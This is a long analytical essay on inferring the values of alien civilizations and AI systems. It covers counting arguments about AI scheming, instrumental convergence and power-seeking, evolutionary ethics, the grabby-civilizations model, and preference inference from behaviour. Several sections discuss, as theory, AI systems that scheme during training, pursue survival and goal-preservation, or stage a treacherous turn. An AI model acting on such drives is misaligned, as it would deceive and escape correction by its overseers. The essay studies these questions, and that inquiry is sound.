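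Some readers replied that the addition example counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a network computes. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones do, so if one counts settings, one should expect networks to generalise. The same idea can revive the argument about goals. If one goal takes 10 bits to specify and another takes 30, random strings of bits will specify the shorter one about a million (2^20) times as often. Human values look complicated, so random strings should rarely specify them.

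However, the number of bits needed to specify a goal depends on the language used to describe it. Human values would have a short description in a language with a short word for "whatever people want", and a system trained on human text might have something like that word. Belrose and Pope add that an efficient language gives short descriptions to whatever is likely, so calling a goal simple in such a language only repeats that it is likely.

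Carlsmith himself relies more on a looser argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so without a specific reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves serious weight. In reply to Belrose and Pope, he gives the example of Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to put a good deal of weight on his having chosen a Chinese one. If we then learn that Bob went golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, counting would have misled us about his leisure time, but we have little reason to change our minds about the restaurant. Likewise, the success of neural networks counts against scheming only if someone can identify the feature that training favours and show that schemers lack it. A schemer pursues the same goal during training and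 afterwards, so in one sense it generalises well.

Carlsmith also asks how a critic of indifference would treat a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. Most of us would start by giving each resident about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the murderer. The example shows that rejecting indifference in every case goes too far. But goals, unlike people and restaurants, don't come in units that everyone counts the same way.

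Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to counting arguments can't support so low a figure, since refuting an argument for a high probability does not establish a low one. They support the figure with brief claims about the kinds of network that training favours, and Carlsmith agrees that good evidence of this sort should outweigh any counting argument. Nobody has comparable evidence about alien civilizations, because there is only one known civilization to check a prediction against.

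### Instrumental convergence

An agent's means may be easier to predict than its ends. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless somebody counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things help with so many goals that most intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gets more computers.

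Even a modest goal might lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to check that there really are 32. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use matter from other stars to defend it. Bostrom points out that expansion takes little of an agent's own resources once it can build a probe that copies itself, since it only has to build the first one. He also says the thesis is weaker when others have already taken everything within an agent's reach, or when an agent wants to change its goals so that partners can trust it.

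J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) tests the thesis with decision theory. Gallow first distinguishes the claim that having something would help an agent from the claim that the agent will try to get it. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it takes and the risk of failure.

Gallow then imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. A function D gives a number D(W) to each way the world could turn out, W, according to how much Sia wants it. We draw these numbers at random and independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. Sia chooses the act A with the highest expected utility:

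EU(A) = sum over all W of D(W) × P_A(W)

Here P_A(W) is the probability of W if she does A. In a one-off decision between any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. This is true even if one act gains her a fortune and the other gains her nothing, because a random D is as likely to rank the outcome with the fortune lower as higher.

When there are three or more acts, Sia can have a slight bias towards those that leave less to chance. If we draw the numbers from identical normal distributions, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. That square root is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for one with two equally likely results, and about 0.32 for one with ten, because averages vary less than single draws. An act whose expected utility varies more is more likely to be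 either the best or the worst. Gallow sees no reason to think this bias would favour better technology or reasoning, whose results are often hard to foresee.

He finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. In many simple cases she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, because if she keeps them, her future self will choose what she now prefers. She also tends to choose whatever leaves her more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today or wait and choose from four others. If she expects to choose the best of the four, she takes today's prize only if it is the best of all five, so the probability that she takes it is 1/5.

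This bias can work against survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Random desires make her more likely to play, because only playing leads to further choices. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but at best weakly supports the claim that superintelligent machines would be catastrophic by default.

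Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He defines power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the additional lotteries extend the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that situation, and would even accept some small risk to reach it. Survival fits this definition of power fairly well, since a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same results as if it had died. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore it.

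The two results differ partly because they allow the agent to care about different things. Gallow's Sia may have preferences about the act itself, and might rather keep calculating pi than take a break to gather resources. Tarsney's comparison treats an outcome as the same however the agent reaches it. His definition of power also rarely settles a real choice, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no notion of power that agents with random goals would tend to pursue can rank every pair of options. The prediction improves for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which suggests that convergence is least useful for predicting the behavior of the weak systems we can safely observe.

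Both of them assume a lot about how agents choose, and other critics have questioned further assumptions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's conclusion by arguing that the case for power-seeking may also depend on technical assumptions about how developers build a system. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

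Of the ideas Gallow tested, the idea that agents will protect their goals held up best, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to do so. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue a goal it has. An agent might have a reason to keep its goal if it believes that its later behaviour would be wrong, but they point out that the convergence thesis cannot rely on moral beliefs. Much depends on whether the choice is judged before or after the goal is abandoned. An agent that compares futures by its present goals will usually see a loss in giving them up, even if it would not mind afterwards.

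### What shared means reveal about ends

If agents with very different goals seek the same means, we learn little about their goals by seeing them do so. Suppose we think a distant civilization is equally likely to be benevolent or indifferent to other species, and that 80% of benevolent civilizations and 90% of indifferent ones would spread to nearby stars. If we then see it spreading, the probability that it is benevolent falls only from 50% to 47%. If we instead learned that it could spread but chose not to, the probability would rise to 67%. Holding back is more informative here because it is rarer, so the same ten-point difference makes benevolent civilizations twice as likely as indifferent ones to do it. Fear or a lack of interest could still explain it.

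Convergence on means can bring agents with the same end into conflict. Two machines whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might cooperate, but if each machine's goal is to do the calculating itself, they would compete for the same computers. Convergence can also make agents with different ends look alike for a time, as happens before a treacherous turn.

### Convergence on moral truth

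Another argument is that two civilizations that had never met could come to value similar ends on reflection, if there are moral facts that hold whatever anybody thinks of them. Intelligent aliens would presumably agree with us that 7 is a prime number, because they could work it out for themselves. Perhaps sufficiently intelligent agents would discover moral facts too, and come to act on them.

The argument works only if moral facts exist, intelligent agents can discover them, and discovering them motivates those agents. If each of these claims has a 70% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is about 34%. Even then, the agents would share our values only to the extent that human values are close to the moral truth. An alien civilization might, for example, have discovered that some common human practice is terrible.

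Most of Bostrom's objections concern motivation. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could know every moral fact and not care. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom argues, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override any moral belief, or it might lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts while being excellent at planning. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, but is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be very good at arranging for all his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

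Human moral disagreement also casts doubt on convergence. Philosophers have the same kind of brain and have read many of the same books, but they disagree about whether pleasure is the only good and whether the ends can justify the means. A defender of convergence can answer that humans are not intelligent or impartial enough, or have not had enough time. That may be true, but then the human record so far gives the argument for convergence little support.

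Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon question whether "intelligence" keeps the same meaning throughout the case for catastrophic risk from AI. In their view, the claim that machines will surpass humans is about general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is only about skill at finding means to given ends. General intelligence, as we know it in humans, includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. A machine with general intelligence could therefore reconsider a goal such as making paperclips, and one without it might not surpass humans in the way the argument requires.

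The objection identifies a real gap, but it doesn't show that a reflective machine would arrive at good goals. People can ask whether they should care more about strangers than about their own children, and most keep favoring their children. An agent that can predict and plan better than anyone who opposes it may also be dangerous without questioning its goals. The distinction affects what we could infer from a distant civilization's technology. A working starship would be good evidence that its builders could find ways to achieve their goals, but much weaker evidence that they had ever asked whether those goals were worth pursuing.

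## What evolution suggests about the values of aliens

Unless life elsewhere is very different from life here, the process that produces alien minds begins with natural selection. Biologists know a good deal about how selection shapes what animals want, so we may be able to estimate alien values better by reasoning from evolution than by counting possible minds. Evolution also gives us reasons to expect values that would shock us, as Charles Darwin illustrated with an example about bees.

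### Darwin's bees

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. Such an animal enjoys the company of its fellows and feels some sympathy for them. It also has desires such as hunger, which are strong but brief and hard to recall afterwards. If it abandons a companion to eat, its social instinct will outlast its hunger, and if it has a good memory, it will regret what it did. Once the species has language, its members can also tell one another how they ought to behave.

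Darwin thought that consciences could approve of different things. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees do kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill daughters that would become queens. Intelligent bees would have a sense of right and wrong, but they might feel guilty about letting a brother live.

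The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a "superior bee" would want a milder way of controlling the population. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had killed infant girls for the same purpose. Sidgwick was in effect asking what the bees would value on reflection. Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives a more general reason to doubt that reflection would make them agree with us. We can judge one of our values only by relying on others. A bee that questioned the killing would have to appeal to something else it cared about. If that was the good of the hive, it might decide that the killing was right.

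Street similarly asks us to imagine that humans had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father, and whose females soon afterwards accept the killers as mates. Or we might have evolved like social insects and seen our own survival as good only when it was useful to the community. Street thinks selection acts on tendencies simpler than moral judgements, such as a bird's urge to feed its young, and that these tendencies influence the judgements of creatures able to reflect. She does not claim that genes fix particular moral judgements, but we would probably have reached very different ones if our tendencies had been very different.

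The same reasoning predicts some agreement between alien values and ours. A creature that saw an action's danger to itself as a reason to take it would leave few descendants on any planet. Street says the same of a creature that attacked its offspring. But queen bees attack some of theirs and bees thrive, so even a prediction this safe depends on how a species reproduces.

Street describes her evolutionary claims as speculative and warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. She argues mainly against the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone values. On her account, selection favoured certain values because of the behaviour they produced, whether or not the values were true. If she is right, finding that aliens also value fairness would be evidence that their ancestors faced problems similar to those ours faced, but much weaker evidence that both species had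 discovered a moral truth.

### What convergent evolution can predict

Separate lineages often evolve similar solutions to the same problem, which biologists call convergent evolution. Eyes have evolved independently many times, for example, because light is useful to most animals that can detect it. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum applied this reasoning to aliens in his 2020 book *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he expects life on other planets to be as diverse as life on Earth, but thinks we can learn a great deal about alien behaviour from the functions that animals' features serve.

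*A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past* quotes passages in which Kershenbaum traces a path from movement to social behaviour, communication, intelligence and language. He finds it hard to see how a social, intelligent species with language could fail to develop complex technology. He also thinks violence may be necessary for large-scale cooperation. In *The Zoologist's Guide*, a University of Cambridge article about his book, he says we could justifiably call aliens human if they had intelligence, language, culture and "a society like ours". But intelligent bees would also have a society, and we want to know how much it would be like ours.

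*The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Todd and Miller, 2017) makes more specific predictions. Food tends to come in patches, whether on a savanna or under the ice of a distant moon, so animals have to decide when to leave one patch and look for another. They do best to leave when the patch yields less than they could get on average by moving on, allowing for the time and energy the journey takes. Many species come close to this with a simple rule, such as leaving after a certain time without finding anything. People search their memories in a similar way. When asked to list animals, they may name several big cats, run out, and move on to pets.

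Todd and Miller suggest that evolution adapted the mechanisms for finding food to search for mates and then for ideas, and would probably do something similar elsewhere. This could make an alien's way of thinking partly familiar. But two species could use the same search rule to look for very different things.

Todd and Miller's prediction about disgust is closer to a prediction about values. Parasites probably exist wherever complex life does, so intelligent aliens should have evolved an aversion to sources of infection. Humans have a related feeling toward people who lie and cheat. Sharing this emotion with aliens would not necessarily help us get along with them, and Todd and Miller warn that aliens might find us disgusting.

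Species could differ in their loyalties in the same way. In Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), the anthropologist Jerome Barkow imagines a species whose intelligence evolved through conflict with a rival species instead of conflict between groups of its own kind. He thinks its members might be "obligate xenophobes" who would consider peace with aliens insane and would search for signals from space to find enemies. Darwin's account of conscience allows for such a species, because he thought animals feel sympathy only for members of their own community.

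*Alien Axiology*, an online essay, argues that all intelligent species will instead converge on cooperation. Any civilization may one day meet a stronger one, so it should not abuse weaker neighbours, because doing so could invite the same treatment. This is a reason for restraint only if the stronger civilization would find out how the other had behaved and respond accordingly. The essay sets aside the many species that humans have driven to extinction because it considers most of the harm unintentional, but a civilization that had nothing against humans could harm them in the same way.

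The more limited claim that advanced technology may require some cooperation between agents is easier to defend. In *What Can We Reasonably Predict Concerning Alien Religion and Ethics?*, the philosopher Kelly Smith suggests that to become capable of interstellar communication, pavement ants would have to either abandon the hive system or form hives that acted as individuals and dealt with one another. If so, the claim may hold even for a species in which an "individual" is a whole nest. Such a species could still treat outsiders however it liked.

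### One planet

The case for convergence is much stronger for eyes than for technological civilization. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, although all of them were on Earth and shared a common ancestor. Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part II* points out that technological civilization appeared in only one of millions of lineages over the 600 million years since complex life began. Its existence here also tells us very little about how common it is, because anyone able to ask the question must already belong to a technological civilization.

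If many kinds of animal could develop advanced technology, alien civilizations might be common and have very different values. They would be rare, but might have more in common with us, if only a narrow set of circumstances leads to advanced technology. With humans as the only example, we can't tell which of our traits were necessary for developing it and which were accidents. Long childhoods, for instance, may have been essential, or they may just be a trait we share with other apes.

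Todd and Miller limit their predictions to minds that evolved naturally and have not yet redesigned themselves or built artificial intelligence. A civilization that can cross interstellar space may have done both long ago.

### Selection after biology

Selection can continue without genes. Agents whose values lead them to acquire more territory will come to control more of the universe. Jim Buhler develops this idea in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, building on 1998 work by the economist Robin Hanson. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to expand, but some goals give it more. A civilization that values expansion for its own sake will probably spread further than one that regards its own spread as pollution. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect the civilizations with the most resources to have values that favour expansion, even if most civilizations do not.

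Buhler thinks this selection could occur both between civilizations and within them. Civilizations may have little opportunity to compete until they meet, whereas factions inside one could compete for as long as it lasts. He expects the internal competition to matter much more unless a civilization permanently fixes its values early. To see why the timing matters, suppose 1% of a civilization's colonies value expansion for its own sake and grow 1% faster per generation than the rest. They would still make up less than 3% of the total after 100 generations, but after 1,000 they would outnumber the others by about 200 to 1.

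Buhler doubts the selection effect mainly because agents with other values could colonize space first and pursue their goals afterwards. He cites Carl Shulman, who argued in 2012 that agents who want the universe to be full of happy people would expand almost as eagerly as agents who want only to expand. The selection effect would then be weak, because both kinds would behave alike while the competition lasted.

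The speed of light also limits how much an eager civilization can gain, as one reader of Buhler's essay pointed out. A civilization expanding at 90% of the speed of light fills almost six times the volume that one expanding at 50% fills in the same time. But if advanced technology lets both get close to the limit, the difference nearly disappears. At 99.9%, a civilization gains less than 3% more volume than at 99%. Delays also matter little. If a civilization expands for a billion years, spending the first million years on a debate about ethics reduces its final volume by about 0.3%.

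Another reader thought the effect was extremely weak between civilizations and fairly weak within them. In the one case we know, the people competing to control advanced AI seem "more grabby than average but not drastically so". Buhler replied that humans have not yet begun to colonize space, so the relevant competition has not started. His reply is reasonable, but it also means we have no evidence of the effect he predicts.

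Buhler also thinks the argument supports the conclusion that the most powerful civilizations don't care much about suffering. A reader suggested that the most advanced technology might require computer processes that suffer, so civilizations that refused to create them would fall behind. But there may be other ways to develop equally good technology, in which case compassion need not be a handicap. Even if there are none, a civilization that hated suffering could accept some of it to stay competitive, and try to prevent more later. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect the most powerful civilizations to tolerate suffering, but less reason to expect them to be indifferent to it.

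Other filters may operate long before a civilization leaves its planet. In one version of the argument, there is a series of competitions, each with few winners. Some kinds of chemistry and some planets produce intelligent life sooner than others. One species comes to dominate its planet, then the richest societies and companies within that species build the first advanced AI. On Earth, the values that matter most for the distant future might be those of between ten and ten thousand people. If similar competitions take place elsewhere, the winners may resemble one another more than aliens in general do.

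This account is limited because every stage of it comes from our own history. Humans reached advanced computing through competing companies, but we don't know whether a hive species would have companies. The account also doesn't specify how strong each filter is, and many weak filters might leave a wide variety of values.

AI could also undo the effects of earlier selection. Another of Buhler's readers observed that some civilizations may lose control of their AI systems, whose values could then be much less predictable than those of any evolved species. Those values would depend on how the systems' makers had trained them, and natural selection is at best a loose analogy for that training.

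### The grabby civilizations model

All of this matters more if large expanding civilizations are common. In 2021 Hanson and three co-authors published a model that predicts them, based on the surprisingly early date at which humans seem to have appeared. They call such civilizations "grabby", which is where Buhler's thesis gets its name. The claim that expansion favours certain values would still make sense if the model were wrong.

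The model starts from an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. Intelligent life may require several very unlikely steps, perhaps including the origin of life and the origin of complex cells. If a step usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable, the probability that it has happened by time t is small and roughly proportional to t. If n such steps have to happen in order, the probability that they have all happened is:

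P(t) ∝ tⁿ

Under this power law, a planet's chance of producing a civilization rises steeply with how long it stays habitable. With three hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a thousand times as likely to produce one, as long as both probabilities remain small. Some planets around small, dim stars might stay habitable for trillions of years, compared with about 5.5 billion for Earth. Most civilizations should therefore appear far in the future. Hanson and his co-authors calculate that even with only one or two hard steps and short-lived planets, humans would be among the earliest 10% of civilizations.

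They resolve the puzzle by supposing that later civilizations never get the chance to appear. If grabby civilizations soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising, then any civilization that begins on an empty planet has to do so early, and our date is typical. Astronomers have measured the age of the universe and of the Earth, but the model's main assumptions about civilizations go well beyond what anyone has observed:

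| Assumption | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| Civilizations appear at a rate that follows a power law | One civilization, late in its planet's habitable period |
| Grabby civilizations expand at close to the highest practical speed | No interstellar colonization |
| They survive for cosmic periods of time | One civilization, a few thousand years old |
| They make visible changes to the regions they control | No such regions |
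| They prevent new civilizations from arising there | No known case |

The model predicts that humanity, if it survives long enough, will most likely meet a grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. By the time a typical grabby civilization has neighbours on every side, it will control between 100,000 and 10 million galaxies. These numbers are only as reliable as the model's assumptions. The model also doesn't directly predict what grabby civilizations value, apart from whatever leads them to expand.

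### What our early arrival can show

Critics of the model deny that our early arrival supports it. A future takeover cannot have caused humans to appear when they did, so it does not explain the timing in the ordinary sense. Defenders can answer that it still makes the timing less surprising. Suppose a thousand civilizations like ours will ever arise if grabby ones take over, and a million if they don't. If we treat ourselves as a random one of these civilizations, we are certain to be among the first thousand in the first case and have a 1 in 1,000 chance in the second. Our early arrival then multiplies the odds of a takeover by 1,000.

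However, this calculation needs prior odds, and it is hard to say where they would come from. They have to be the odds someone would give if they knew when habitable planets form and how long they last, but not how old the universe was when their own civilization appeared. Nobody has ever been in that position. If the prior odds were a million to one against a takeover, the updated odds would still be a thousand to one against it.

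The same facts can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose that grabby civilizations would eventually contain a million times as many individuals as the thousand young ones. If they take over, a random individual has about a one-in-a-million chance of living in a young civilization like ours. If they don't, and all civilizations are the same size, the chance of living in one of the first thousand is 1 in 1,000. Finding ourselves in a young civilization then divides the odds of a takeover by 1,000. Whether this counts for or against the model depends on whether we think of ourselves as a random young civilization or a random individual, which is another version of the reference class problem.

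The critics add that the model's five assumptions all have to be true, and any of them could fail. Interstellar travel might be impossible, or every civilization might destroy itself before it spreads. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilizations would not survive their own weapons for long, so any civilization that lasted long enough to colonize the galaxy would be peaceful. But such obstacles would have to stop nearly every aggressive civilization, because even a few that got past them could end up with most of the territory.

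### Civilizations that stay quiet

A civilization could also expand without being easy to see. Hanson and his co-authors think that fast expansion may require enough energy to change regions of space visibly, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors. The critics reply that such construction takes time, and that small probes might run on nuclear fuel gathered along the way. A civilization might want to spread in order to study the universe or watch for threats, and it could do either without transforming the universe. It might also expect to meet others and prefer to share territory with them, and leaving the stars as they are would then look less hostile.

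Other civilizations might stop expanding or never begin. The writer Stanisław Lem suggested in 1964 that advanced civilizations might reach a limit on how much information they can handle and withdraw into their surroundings. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković considered civilizations that save their resources for billions of years, until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. A civilization might also stay home because it doesn't care what happens elsewhere, or because it fears that colonies would create suffering on a large scale. If that last motive is common, compassion could be rarer among the civilizations we meet than among civilizations in general.

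A civilization may find it difficult to keep all its members at home. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that once interstellar probes take few resources to launch, a small group could send them even if everyone else in its civilization objected. The majority might then expand to prevent this. A civilization that stays quiet for a billion years would therefore need either very stable agreement among its members or very effective control over them, and the two would suggest different values.

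Fear could keep a civilization quiet too. On the "dark forest" hypothesis, civilizations hide because they expect others to attack. Todd and Miller also think that prudent aliens would reveal as little as possible. A peaceful species that knew nothing about its neighbours would have as much reason to hide as a hostile one. If kind and hostile civilizations are equally likely to stay silent, silence isn't evidence of either kindness or hostility.

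Even a message from aliens might not help much in estimating their values. Todd and Miller expect a cautious civilization to leave out its location, appearance and ethics, and perhaps to send only some large prime numbers. They would pay more attention to the signal's power and duration than to its content, because power and duration are harder to fake, but these would show only what the senders could do.

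## What behaviour alone can reveal about preferences

Even if we could watch everything a civilization's members did and hear everything they said, we would still have to work out what they wanted. Philosophers took up this problem in the second half of the twentieth century, with human strangers in mind. Computer scientists faced it again when they tried to program computers to learn people's preferences from their choices.

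### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". Once she has picked out his words for "yes" and "no", she can test her guess by pointing at other animals and asking "Gavagai?" He says yes to a second rabbit and no to an owl. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" would fit his answers equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts. So would "Lo, another manifestation of rabbithood". Quine thought there was no fact about which translation was right.

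The difference could matter if the speaker said he wanted to protect gavagai. He might care about each rabbit, or only that rabbits continue to exist, in which case he might not mind if someone ate this one.

If a speaker applies his word for rabbits to an owl, the word might cover owls too, or he might have mistaken the owl for a rabbit. An interpreter therefore has to work out meanings and beliefs together, as Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the world, by the interpreter's own standards, and then works out what the speaker's words would have to mean.

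In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) applied charity to desires as well. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain and how he would move in other circumstances, and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. Two of his six principles do the most to determine Karl's desires. The Rationalization Principle requires us to give Karl beliefs and desires that make his behaviour sensible. If his arm goes up, raising it should be a good idea given those beliefs and desires. The Principle of Charity requires us to give him the desires he ought to have, which in practice means the ones we have, or would have in his place.

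Suppose Karl drinks a glass of paraffin. His behaviour makes sense if he is thirsty and thinks the glass holds water, but also if he knows it is paraffin and wants to be ill. By the principle of charity, we would assume he is thirsty, and for a human that is probably correct. If an alien drank the paraffin, the same principle would lead us to think it had made a mistake, although paraffin might be its normal food.

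Lewis saw that the crude version of charity requires too much agreement. In his improved version, Karl and the rest of us share basic values but have different desires because our beliefs differ. Even this holds only approximately, since Karl's upbringing may have changed his basic values or led him to like raw eel. Lewis expected the problem to have a solution for almost anyone "within the limits of human possibility". In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl is not a unique being. Other people help us interpret Karl, but we would have no others of its kind to help us interpret the first alien civilization we met.

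McGinn (1986) argued in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that we can interpret people without charity, that is, without assuming that their beliefs are mostly true. If interpretation required that assumption, he argued, the sceptical worry that we might be badly wrong about the world could not arise, and it plainly does. Charity about desires seems even less necessary, since most of us can follow the plans of a murderer whose aims we find appalling. But we can follow them because we are familiar with jealousy and revenge. Charity makes social projection a rule of interpretation, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that the stranger resembles us.

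### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formal statement of how much an agent values each action in each situation, and a program searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first papers on it in 2000. Their method looks for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is useful because many people can drive, but few could write down everything they want from a car journey. A reward function could also guide a machine on roads the driver never took, where a record of the driver's movements would be useless.

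Behaviour usually fits more than one reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe how Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh classified these ambiguities in 2016. "Representational" ambiguity is harmless because doubling every reward, or adding five to each, doesn't change the best behaviour. "Experimental" ambiguity matters more, but observers can remove it with enough experiments. For example, a driver who always takes the coast road may like the sea or may be in a hurry. If he still takes it when roadworks make it slow, he probably likes the sea.

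That works if the driver always acts in his own best interest. Since people do not, researchers usually assume that they make random errors, and that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. In the standard formula, the probability of choosing an action a is:

P(a) ∝ exp(α × value of a)

Here α measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With α = 1, someone choosing between two roads whose values differ by one unit will take the better one about 73% of the time. If the person takes the coast road on 73 of 100 trips, a program can reverse this calculation and infer that the coast road is worth one unit more.

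Many human errors are systematic, though. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that allows only for random error treats every cigarette as further evidence that the smoker wants to smoke, so more data increases its confidence in the wrong answer.

### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

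Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without knowing how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by two things: a reward function R, and a planner p, which is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The agent's behaviour is a policy π, a complete list of what it does in every situation:

p(R) = π

The observer is assumed to know the agent's policy, π, perfectly, which is very generous. The policy covers how the agent acts when it is tired, threatened or in complete control, so further observation would add nothing. The only remaining task is to infer the reward function, R, from π. But π alone doesn't determine R, just as knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 doesn't determine either number.

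Their first theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever reward function it is given. An observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. Behaviour also rules out few planners, only those that would not produce it under any reward function.

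Even the most cautious way of helping an agent can serve it badly if you know only how it behaves. Suppose a creature always picks a blue door over a red one, and you want to help by opening a door for it. Each door is worth between −1 and 1 to the creature, so the worst mistake, opening a door worth −1 when the other is worth 1, means a loss of 2. If you open the blue door because the creature always picks it, you risk that full loss. If you toss a coin, the average loss is 1 when the doors differ as much as possible, whichever is better. No strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

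Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the general version in 2017. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of a policy, meaning how much less reward it earns than the best policy for R would. Then for any policy π that a helper might follow:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In words, for every policy there is some reward function on which it does at least half as badly as the worst possible mistake. This is a worst-case bound. A helper with good reason to think the creature likes the blue door can expect to do much better, but that reason must come from something other than the creature's choices.

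### Three explanations of the blue door

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" explanations that fit any behaviour whatever. Applied to the creature, they look like this:

| Explanation | Value of blue | Value of red | How it chooses | Which door to open for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes blue regardless of value | Makes no difference |
| It rationally wants what it does | 1 | 0 | Takes the door with the higher value | Blue |
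| It wants the reverse and is perfectly irrational | −1 | 0 | Takes the door with the lower value | Red |

A creature that goes to the blue door may be moving mechanically, like a wind-up toy, with no preference. It may like the blue door and act on that preference. Or it may hate the blue door but always choose the opposite of what it prefers, so it behaves exactly like a creature that likes the blue door.

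Most people would look for a more sensible explanation. Perhaps the creature likes seeds, its keeper used to put them behind the blue door, and it has not noticed that he moved them last week. This explanation can also be reversed, so that the creature hates seeds but plans so badly that it keeps looking for them.

All of these explanations predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wants to predict the creature's choices can ignore the difference. But they have different implications for what would be good for the creature and for what would happen if its planner changed. If a trainer taught the creature to pursue its aims more effectively, it would keep choosing blue under the second explanation and switch to red under the third. AI developers change planners whenever they make a system more capable, and an alien civilization that redesigned its members' minds would do the same.

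### Why simplicity does not help

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour contain a description of it, because you can recover the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
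2. Given that description, it takes only a few more lines to build each degenerate explanation. For the second one, a program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. Anyone can reverse an explanation by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. An explanation and its reversal have almost the same length.
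4. A sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it also has to specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes.

Suppose that describing a person's behaviour takes a million bits, that a degenerate explanation takes 100 bits more, and that a sensible one takes 10,000 more. Under the usual rule, each additional bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so the degenerate explanation would be 2^9,900 times as probable as the sensible one. Observing the behaviour could never change that ratio, because both explanations fit it perfectly.

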